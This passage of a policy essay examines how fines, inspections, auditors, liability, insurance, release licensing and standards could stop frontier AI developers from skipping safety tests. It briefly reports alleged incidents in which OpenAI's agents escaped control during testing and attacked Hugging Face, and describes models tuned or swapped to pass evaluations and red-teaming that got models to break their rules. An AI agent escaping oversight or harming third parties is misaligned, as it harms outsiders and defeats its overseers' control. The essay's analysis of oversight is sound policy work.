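Even if a law did require all six weeks of tests, someone would have to notice when a developer stopped after two, and the penalty would have to cost the developer more than it had saved. Economists usually trace this reasoning to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A firm that cares only about money gains from a safety shortcut when

*G* > *p*(*F* + *L*).

*G* is the gain from the shortcut, *p* is the chance that the authorities detect and prove it, *F* is the penalty, and *L* is the firm's other losses if caught, such as legal fees and lost customers. Because *p* multiplies the losses, even constant inspection has little effect when the losses are small, and a huge fine has no effect if nobody inspects.

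### What a week's head start is worth

The fine under California's S.B. 53 can reach $1 million per violation, as the law firm Jenner & Block notes. Whether that would stop a large developer from launching a week early depends on figures that companies don't publish, so all of these are assumptions:

- The company's revenue is $26 billion a year, or $500 million a week.
- Launching a week early raises revenue by 10% for one week, and half of the extra $50 million is profit. *G* is therefore $25 million, a quarter of the gain from the four-week head start in the earlier example.
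- *p* is 25%.
- *L* is $4 million.
- The shortcut counts as one violation and brings the maximum fine.

The company's expected loss is 25% of $5 million, or $1.25 million, so the shortcut leaves it $23.75 million ahead. Better detection alone can't remove the incentive, because even if the state caught every shortcut, the company would lose $5 million each time and still gain $25 million. To offset the gain with *p* at 25%, the fine would have to be at least $25 million ÷ 0.25 − $4 million = $96 million, or about 0.37% of annual revenue.

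Other penalties give different results under the same assumptions:

| Penalty | Loss if caught | Expected loss | Does the shortcut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $5 million | $1.25 million | Yes |
| $3 million for a repeat violation | $7 million | $1.75 million | Yes |
| $1 million a day, for 100 days | $104 million | $26 million | No, narrowly |
| 0.1% of annual revenue | $30 million | $7.5 million | Yes |
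| 3% of annual revenue | $784 million | $196 million | No |
| $1 million, and four weeks off the market at $25 million a week | $105 million | $26.25 million | No, narrowly |

A fine of 3% of revenue, the EU maximum for a company this large, would deter the shortcut even if the regulator had only a 3.2% chance of proving it. But regulators seldom impose the maximum, and a fine of 0.1% of revenue would not deter it. The larger fines for repeat violations in New York and Illinois make little difference here, but a daily fine grows for as long as the company hides the breach.

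A court could also make the company give up its profit from the shortcut. That is fair but doesn't deter on its own, because a company with a one-in-four chance of losing its gain would still keep three quarters of it on average.

The assumption about *L* is the weakest. If proof of a shortcut cost the company $99 million in cancelled contracts, a $1 million fine would be enough. A small fine may therefore matter mainly as an official finding that customers and courts can rely on. However, managers may underestimate *p*, and a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date may not care much about a fine that shareholders will pay.

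### Harms too large to fine

A law that makes companies pay for the disasters they cause, but doesn't penalize shortcuts themselves, can leave shortcuts profitable because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company has assets of $100 billion, and a shortcut worth $2 billion to it raises the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point. The shortcut adds $10 billion in expected harm but only $1 billion in expected losses for the company, so the company still gains by taking it.

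If a catastrophe destroyed the market for AI, the company would be ruined anyway, so the threat of a fine would not deter it further. In the worst cases, no court would be left to collect the fine. Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that rules applied before any harm occurs have the advantage over liability when firms could not pay for the damage or would probably escape a lawsuit.

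For catastrophic risks, authorities have to penalize a company for skipping a required test, before anyone is hurt and while the company is still solvent. But at that stage no accident has alerted them to the breach, so they have to look for it.

### Finding a shortcut

A company's own reports are the easiest source of information to obtain, but the company controls them. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. That gap doesn't prove a breach of S.B. 53, which defines reportable incidents narrowly. A developer can also classify an incident as too minor to report.

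A company can also avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them, so a reporting duty without a duty to monitor favours the company that monitors least. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites OpenAI's claim that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

Inspectors can check for themselves. The best evidence that this works comes from *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012). The researchers compared 409 workplaces in dangerous industries that California's workplace safety agency had randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell 9.4% and their cost fell 26% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others.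 They found no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales.

This result is convincing because the inspections were assigned at random, whereas inspectors normally go where something has already gone wrong. Random selection also stops firms from predicting a visit. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a regulator could inspect all of them and randomise the date, or which model's test records it asks to see. But AI inspectors have no settled list of faults to look for, as workplace inspectors do with hazards such as unguarded saws. Catastrophes are also too rare for a regulator to judge inspections by counting them, as it can with workplace injuries.

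A firm can also show inspectors something other than what it sells. For years Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. Researchers exposed the difference in emissions by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. A developer could likewise give inspectors a more cautious version of its model, so they would need to confirm that the weights and settings they test are the ones in use.

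Whistleblowers know about shortcuts that leave no trace outside the company, such as the missing four weeks of tests. Companies can keep them quiet by dividing the work so that few people see the whole plan, or by making employees fear for their careers. Money helps overcome that fear. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the large frauds they studied in American health care and 14% in other industries. Health care whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, but health care differs from the other industries in other ways too. S.B. 53 protects some employees but offers them no reward.

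Investigators who arrive after an incident know what to look for, but they depend on the company's records, and a company can keep few logs or hand them over slowly. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. An OpenAI spokesperson said, however, that the company had engaged constructively with the office and would continue to (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI*).

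### Who chooses the auditor

External auditors can inspect a company more closely and more often than a small government office can. But the company usually chooses and pays its own auditor and can replace one who finds too many problems, which gives the auditor a reason to please it.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state already required polluting factories to hire private auditors each year. The researchers randomly put about half of 473 factories under new rules for two years. A lottery assigned each factory's auditor, a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, and independent engineers repeated some of the measurements to check them. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

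Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the particulate limit, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit. The factories they audited then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest ones improved.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements mattered most. Some of the same audit firms worked under both sets of rules and reported more honestly under the new ones, which suggests that the problem was incentives rather than a shortage of competent auditors. Chimney smoke is easier to measure twice than the quality of a red-teaming exercise, but a second team could still rerun a sample of a developer's tests.

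In a later experiment by the same researchers, detection improved but penalties didn't. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes how they arranged for Gujarat's regulator to inspect a random group of factories more often. Those factories were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for breaking the limits. But the regulator was no more likely to impose costly penalties on them than on the others, and their average pollution did not fall significantly.

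### California's rules for AI auditors

In September 2026 California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors. The first gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for certifying "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). An auditor can lose its certification for conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports or poor cybersecurity. The agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

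The second law covers everyone who audits an AI company's compliance with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public register by January 2029, and after that nobody may sell or conduct such an audit without registering. People can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

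Neither law adopts the main features of the Gujarat reform. Companies may still choose their auditors and pay them at market rates, though S.B. 813 bars a certified organisation from accepting payment that depends on its findings. An auditor could still go easy on a client to win next year's contract. A.B. 1405 forbids auditors to seek or accept a job with a client while taking part in its audit. An earlier version would have extended the ban to 12 months after the audit.

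S.B. 813 also states that it does not require any developer to undergo an audit, and the office of its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls the scheme voluntary. The bill's immediate effect on shortcuts will therefore be small unless another law, a customer or an insurer demands a certified audit. Illinois will require audits from 2028, a year before California's register has to open. If each company picks and pays its own auditor, the outside auditors promised in the White House accord will be in much the same position as Gujarat's old auditors.

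Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed the two bills because they would create a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both bills.

### Boeing's own inspectors

While Boeing was rushing out the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus, its own employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

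The congressional *Final Committee Report* on the Boeing 737 MAX (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) describes strong pressure to avoid any change that would require simulator training for pilots. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required that training. In a 2016 survey, 39% of the responding Boeing employees who did work on the FAA's behalf said they perceived undue pressure.

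Two crashes of Boeing planes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The flight software central to both could at first move part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, but Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees. The FAA officials who agreed to leave the software out of pilots' manuals did not know about the change.

After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had the power to ground the aircraft but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The FAA grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, and after most other countries had done so.

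Boeing paid a criminal fine of $243.6 million in 2021. A year earlier, it had estimated that the grounding would cost it more than $18 billion, over 70 times as much. *L* in the deterrence condition was therefore enormous. Boeing took the shortcuts anyway, probably because its managers did not believe they were risking a crash, and a penalty can't deter people from taking a risk they don't think they are taking.

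Delegation alone didn't cause the crashes, since the FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became much safer. It could never have hired enough engineers to check everything itself. AI regulators have even fewer experts, so they will also depend on developers' staff. Two lessons seem to apply to AI. A developer should have to tell the regulator when it changes a model after testing, such as by training it further or giving it new tools, as Boeing should have done when it changed its software. And employees who do checks for the government need a way to report to it directly and protection from their managers. A.B. 1, the pending California bill, would go further by putting independent evaluators inside the companies.

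### What authorities have done so far

By early December 2026, no state had announced a penalty against a frontier developer under a frontier safety law. New York's and Illinois's laws had not yet taken effect. The European Commission had been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August, and no such fine was publicly known. Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT concerned personal data, not frontier safety.

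The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking S.B. 53. In February, Fortune (2026) reported its claim that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but called the wording "ambiguous". The exchange shows how a management-based rule can lower *p*. When a company writes the rule, a regulator has to prove what the company meant before it can prove a breach.

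In September, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the second, simpler accusation, the group's complaint that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control. Neither accusation is known to have led to a case under S.B. 53.

In response to the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, asserting that it may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California also opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, also noted reports of a Federal Trade Commission inquiry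 into OpenAI and other developers.

California filed its lawsuit on 16 November. In the complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without enough monitoring, failed to follow its own policies and misled the public about its safeguards. The state also calls the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth and speed ahead of safety. It still has to prove these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson told Barmann that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

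The complaint's title page cites two general laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, instead of S.B. 53. The unfair competition law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the maximum would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. But courts can count many more violations than that. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, counting violations by the number of misleading marketing materials and messages about its pelvic mesh implants.

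The court orders that California seeks could matter more to OpenAI than the penalties. The state wants OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the danger to the public and surrender any profits from the violations. An order that limited how OpenAI tests its models would slow it down, and in a race that delay would hurt it more than losing $400,000.

### Lawsuits and insurance

Ordinary lawsuits can punish carelessness that no regulator anticipated. In an American negligence case, the victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Under Judge Learned Hand's well-known test from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a defendant is careless if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm multiplied by the probability that the precaution would have prevented it. In the six-week example, the tests would cost the developer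 $100 million and avoid $200 million of expected harm, so skipping them would be negligent.

A person harmed by an AI model would struggle to prove that the developer's negligence was to blame. They would need the developer's internal files, and would have to persuade a court that the tests the developer skipped would have revealed the fault. If a criminal had used the model, the developer could blame the criminal. A mandate helps the victim, because in many American states the breach of a safety statute can itself establish negligence. California's S.B. 813 also helps careful developers, because it makes an audit to a recognised standard relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, though the audit doesn't settle the case.

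Florida's case is an early test of these theories. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the state sued in June for negligence, deceptive practices and breach of product liability law, accusing OpenAI of releasing ChatGPT while knowing that it harmed users. A win for Florida would do little to settle whether developers are liable for catastrophes that hurt people who never used the product.

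Insurance could make a developer pay every year for the risk of a distant lawsuit. If the developer in the six-week example had to insure against the full $20 billion disaster, and the insurer could see its test plan, dropping four weeks of tests would raise the expected payout by $200 million. The insurer would charge about that much more in premiums, which is twice what the developer would gain from the shortcut. If the policy covered only $2 billion, the premium would rise by about $20 million and the shortcut would still be profitable.

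Insurance also has the opposite effect, known as moral hazard, because a company that has passed its losses to an insurer has less reason to avoid them. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers' efforts to control risk outweigh moral hazard. Insurers can inspect customers, charge careless ones more, refuse to cover them or pay for safety research. Trout also cites critics who point to insurers that have underpriced risk to win customers, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information.

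Trout concludes that insurance has the most potential to reduce catastrophic accidents that harm people other than customers, because the market does little to discipline firms for them. But ordinary policies usually exclude such losses, so a law would have to require the cover. Trout recommends a narrow mandate for catastrophic risks and a single specialised insurer for the few large developers, ideally a mutual, which would be owned by the developers it insures. Having one insurer would avoid a price war. The law would also bar "pure captives", insurers owned by the one company they insure, because these would leave the risk with that company.

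Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research. Under the proposal, members of a mutual would pay for each other's accidents, so they would have a reason to watch each other. But they would also be competitors with secrets to protect, and insurers have no long record of AI disasters to base prices on. American nuclear operators already have a similar arrangement. If an accident costs more than one operator's insurance covers, all of them contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. That would not cover the $20 billion disaster in the example, let alone a trillion-dollar one, so insurance can add to a mandate but can't replace it for the largest risks.

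### Power to block a release

A developer that needs permission to launch can't win customers by skipping the tests required for that permission. A blocked launch brings no *G*, so the regulator doesn't have to guess how large a fine would outweigh it. The power to block a launch works even against a company too poor to pay for the harm it could cause, and it binds rivals equally if they all need permission.

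The regulator will make mistakes, however. Suppose it reviews 100 releases, two of which would each cause $20 billion of harm. Its tests catch 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones. On average it blocks 1.6 dangerous models and 9.8 harmless ones, so about 86% of its blocks are errors. The power to block releases may still be worth having. If each wrongful block costs the developer and the public $1 billion, the errors cost $9.8 billion and the correct blocks prevent $32 billion of harm. If only one release in 1,000 were dangerous, the correct blocks in 100 reviews would prevent an average of $1.6 billion of harm and the errors would cost about $10 billion. With these figures, the benefits of blocking equal the costs when about one release in 160 is dangerous.

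Officials also have their own incentives. They may delay products too long because the public blames them for a disaster they allowed but seldom notices the benefits of a product they held back. Strict deadlines can push them to approve products too soon. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that drugs American regulators approved just before their deadline were more likely than others to leave the market later for safety reasons. The FAA's decision to keep the 737 MAX flying shows that a regulator may hesitate to stop a product even when it has the power to do so.

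A waiting period would reduce the burden of delay. Under American merger law, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, during which officials can ask for more information or go to court. An AI developer could file its completed test results and launch after 30 days unless the regulator objected. This would give officials a chance to notice missing tests without requiring them to approve every launch. It seems sensible while tests are still unreliable, though a regulator with too few experts might not read much of the filing before the 30 days ended.

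Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can already require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model after release. Neither this power nor a requirement to get a licence before release would have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, because the models behind the attack were still in testing. To prevent that kind of harm, a regulator would need authority to halt training or internal use, and inspectors who follow the work closely enough to know when to use that authority.

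## How regulators create safety events and standards

A regulator needs a law behind it before it can halt a training run, and legislatures are slow. Meanwhile, a public body can change what a developer gains from a shortcut in several other ways:

- It can set a date by which companies promise to publish something. No company has to go first, and a late one stands out.
- It can run the same test on every company's model, so that customers can see which is safer.
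- It can offer a prize for safety work that the market doesn't pay for.
- It can host a meeting at which competitors may lawfully share safety methods.
- It can publish a standard, a written account of good practice that buyers can put in contracts, courts can use to judge what was reasonable, and later laws can cite.

### A deadline in Paris

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised that by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, it would publish a safety framework stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

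About a dozen of the 20 companies had published something by the end of the Paris summit, and xAI's document was only a draft. Meta published its framework a week before the summit and Amazon on the opening day, which suggests that the deadline mattered. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before Seoul, so the deadline can explain at most about nine. Mistral, the leading developer in the host country, missed it. No government penalised the latecomers, and the deadline did not improve quality, as SaferAI's median score of 18% showed.

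A deadline set at one summit also depends on the next host caring about it. The host sets the agenda, and most hosts want investment from the companies they would have to criticise. Britain called its 2023 meeting the AI Safety Summit, France chose "AI Action Summit", and India held the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. In Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates he had not come to talk about AI safety. In New Delhi, companies promised to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. Both promises are useful, but neither would make a developer finish its safety tests before a launch.

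### Crash tests for cars

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has published crash-test results for new cars since the late 1970s. In the original test, it drove cars into a barrier at 35 miles an hour, while the law required them to protect their occupants at only 30. Crash energy rises with the square of speed, so the published test involved about 36% more energy than the mandatory one. The law did not require carmakers to do well in the published test, but a poor result might put off customers.

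In 1994, Charles Kahane, a statistician at NHTSA, checked whether the test scores reflected safety in real crashes. In head-on collisions between a car with a good score and one of equal weight with a poor score, the driver of the better car was 20% to 25% less likely to die. The scores therefore reflected real differences in safety, but this doesn't prove that the ratings made carmakers improve their designs, which were changing for other reasons too.

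A private tester's crash results are better evidence that carmakers respond to tests, and they also show how narrow the response can be. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, began testing crashes into the front corner of cars on the driver's side. Many cars did badly, and manufacturers redesigned them. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had good driver's-side ratings, and only one did equally well. Some manufacturers had strengthened only the driver's side. The institute then began rating the passenger side too.

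An AI developer can prepare for a test far more cheaply than a carmaker can rebuild a car. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model, tuned for conversation, in LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes. It came second, but the publicly released version later ranked far lower. NHTSA avoids this problem by buying the cars it tests from dealers. An AI tester could likewise test the model that customers get, and keep its questions secret. Even then, ratings will do less to reduce risks to strangers, since buyers care most about their own safety.

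### Joint tests and public attacks

Ratings also require testers to agree on a method. In late 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. That November, they and Singapore's institute ran the same tests on one of Meta's models and learned that small differences in procedure could change the results. A small gap between rival models' scores is therefore weak evidence of a real difference between them.

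In 2025, American government testers working with OpenAI found two new security flaws in the company's ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

At a public red-teaming event supported by the White House, held at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2023, more than 2,200 people had over 17,000 conversations with eight companies' models. In about 15% of the conversations, participants got a model to break a rule it was supposed to follow. Participants didn't know whose model they were attacking, which probably made it easier for companies to take part but gave customers no reason to prefer one company over another. In October 2024 NIST, the American standards institute, helped run another exercise, in which participants found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave. *Wired* reported ten months later that NIST had never published the results.

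### A prize for finding flaws

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams had to build systems that could find and repair flaws in widely used software without human help. DARPA awarded $29.5 million over the competition, including $4 million to the winner (Team Atlanta), $3 million to Trail of Bits and $1.5 million to Theori.

The organisers planted 70 flaws in the software for the final. The teams' systems found 54 of them (77%) and repaired 43 (61%), compared with 37% and 25% in the semi-final a year earlier. Some of the improvement must have come from better commercial models, which the teams' systems used. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and the average task cost only about $152. The finalists agreed to release their systems as open-source software, so people outside the competition benefited too.

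The prize worked partly because the judges knew where the planted flaws were. They could not score a method for making a model honest this way, because nobody can yet count the lies the method misses. The prize money was also small for a frontier developer. If a week's head start is worth $25 million in profit, as in the earlier example, the top prize would cover about one day of delay. Prizes like this are better at attracting universities and small security firms than at slowing a race between developers.

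### What Washington tests in private

By 2026 the American government was regularly testing frontier models with the developers' consent. In May, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had also updated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

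These agreements let CAISI test models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often provide versions with weakened safeguards, or none, so that testers can see what a model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. Testers can also work in classified settings, which helps with subjects such as nuclear weapons, where a company may not know enough to judge whether a model's answer is dangerous.

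President Trump's executive order in June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a second scheme. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. An earlier draft allowed 90 days and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

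Officials finished the detailed framework on 1 August and discussed it with large technology companies at the White House three days later, but did not publish it. People familiar with the process told Nolan that it covered closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that posed national security risks, though neither phrase had a clear definition. Companies were to submit models that were nearly ready to launch, and their own staff would have limited access during the review. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the 132 pages produced by a lawsuit over a public records request revealed the framework only "very partly". Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that it was still unpublished in mid-October.

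Developers could train for the benchmark, which is a good reason to keep it secret but not to hide which models the framework covers or how long a review may last. Buyers can't ask for a review they don't understand, and a court can't cite an unpublished standard.

Smaller companies complained that they hadn't been shown rules that their largest competitors had seen. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy entrenched the biggest developers. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) had reported that the plan would exempt open models, whose weights anyone can download. An exempt company can launch a month before a rival that waits for its review, but some of these companies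 fear that customers will come to prefer "government-approved" models, and they aren't sure they could submit theirs for review even if they wanted to. The exemption would also cover most leading Chinese models, because they are open.

It is doubtful that the reviews are voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats these events as a licensing regime without a statute. The think tank opposes the administration on many issues, but the sequence of events supports its argument.

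An unofficial licence can slow a launch just as an official one can, but it is a poor substitute for a common rule because officials can delay one company and let its competitor proceed. A developer that expects unequal treatment has a reason to build good relations with the White House, which may be easier than six weeks of tests and do nothing for safety.

### From working practice to legal reference

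A published standard takes longer to create and is harder to interpret loosely. It usually starts as a practice at a few companies. Experts draft the standard, outsiders comment, and an official body adopts the final text. It gains legal force when a law or contract refers to it. Safety frameworks followed this path in about two years, from Anthropic's first framework to the EU's Code of Practice and California's S.B. 53.

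Congress asked NIST to write the AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide for organisations that build or use AI, in a law that took effect at the start of 2021. NIST invited comments that July, published a concept paper and two drafts, and adopted the final version in January 2023 after hearing from more than 240 organisations. The framework is voluntary, but a 2025 Texas law gives a company a defence if it substantially follows NIST's guidance and finds its own violation through an internal review. California's S.B. 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks. A new NIST standard for capability tests would therefore put pressure on these developers without another vote by the state legislature.

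The EU wrote its Code of Practice faster and under more pressure. Nearly 1,000 people joined the process when the AI Office opened it in September 2024. Independent experts chaired the working groups, published three drafts and took comments on each. The AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025, but the final text appeared on 10 July, three weeks before the duties it was meant to explain took effect. The Commission approved it on 1 August.

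Frontier developers had their own workshops with the chairs, and two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave the companies more influence than anyone else. But the chairs needed to know what was technically possible, and only the developers could tell them much about it. Even with this access, Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

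Incumbents have sometimes taken control of a standard. Many American states and cities write the National Electrical Code, a private association's standard, into law. In 1980 the association considered allowing plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Steel pipe makers and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, which lost by 394 to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the leading steel pipe maker could be liable to a plastic pipe maker. A frontier AI standard that only closed models could meet might keep out competitors in a similar way, and with so few companies involved, incumbents would not need to recruit extra voters.

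### What rivals may agree

Antitrust law also limits what competitors can agree to do for safety. American law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain competition, and a safety motive is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work.

Developers that share a method for catching deceptive models are unlikely to face legal trouble, especially if they publish it. They take a much larger legal risk if they agree that none of them will launch before March. In Gan's model, an agreement on speed reduces safety risk far more than shared safety work does, so the most useful agreement may also be the hardest to make lawfully.

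A government host lowers the companies' antitrust risk at a meeting by setting the agenda, keeping records and stopping any discussion of prices or launch dates. But an official's encouragement doesn't exempt an agreement from antitrust law, as the Supreme Court held in a 1940 price-fixing case against oil companies. The White House accord doesn't exempt its signatories' regular meetings either. The signatories could ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object to a particular plan. They would probably need an act of Congress to make a binding agreement on delays.

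### Who should write the details

*AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposes that Congress create an industry body with compulsory membership and a public supervisor. The body would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Brokers must join FINRA to trade, and it can fine members or ban them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals.

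This arrangement allows quick corrections. FINRA's minor rule changes take effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes often take a few months. Members' fees pay for FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, so it can offer market salaries.

| | Government agency | Voluntary forum | Supervised industry body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | NIST | Frontier Model Forum | FINRA |
| Who has to comply | Nobody, until a law or contract requires it | Companies that choose to join | Every firm in the business |
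| Speed of a small change | Months or years | As fast as members agree | Immediate, subject to reversal |
| Strongest penalty | Whatever the law provides | Expulsion | A ban from the business |
| Main weakness | Too few experts, and political pressure | Members can leave | Members may write rules that suit themselves |

Under Thomas's plan, the AI body could set a minimum testing period for every frontier developer. The companies could follow the rule without breaking antitrust law because Congress would have authorised it and a public agency would have approved it. Congress would have to pass a statute, but it could leave the tests to experts.

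The main objection to self-regulation also comes from finance. In 1994 economists found that Nasdaq dealers were avoiding price quotes in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit margins wide. The dealers' association, which later became part of FINRA, was supposed to police them. The SEC responded by requiring more public representation on the association's board. Steele (2026) concludes in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

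An AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, and under Thomas's plan each would have a board seat. Thomas acknowledges that this concentrates power, and wants independent directors and a supervisor willing to step in. The small number would also make members easier to watch. Thomas worries less about barriers to new companies, because frontier models already cost billions of dollars to build. The complaints about the August framework suggest this is too optimistic. A developer of open models may be able to afford the paperwork but still lose out if its competitors define what a safe model is.

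AI companies are planning a weaker body of their own. In July 2026 the US administration was considering a watchdog like FINRA, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). By September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were planning a standards body without government oversight, which they hoped to launch by early 2027.

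The AI safety body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working to set up would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*. The article attributes the change of plan to public opposition from the heads of Meta and Nvidia, after which the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. Meta and most developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, and without them the body couldn't set a common rule.

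Companies that dislike one forum's standard can also join another. By August 2026 a separate group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, had more than 120 members and had proposed its own guidelines, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The government could still give one body a public role. Jay Clayton, who leads the White House's AI task force, may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation, Daws reported in October in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (2026).

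Other proposals would have the government write the detailed rules itself. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a public scale of hazard levels, like those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, with required safeguards at each level. NIST, the national laboratories and the security agencies would publish the scale within six months. This would keep companies from grading their own models. But politics as well as industry can capture officials, and Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setters and auditors to a regulator under White House control.

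For a rule on testing time, the supervised body looks like the best of the three because it is the only one that can change rules quickly and also has compulsory membership. But if the supervising agency lacked the expertise to question a rule, or the willingness to reverse it, the largest developers would in effect be regulating their competitors.

### Tax credits, medals and contracts

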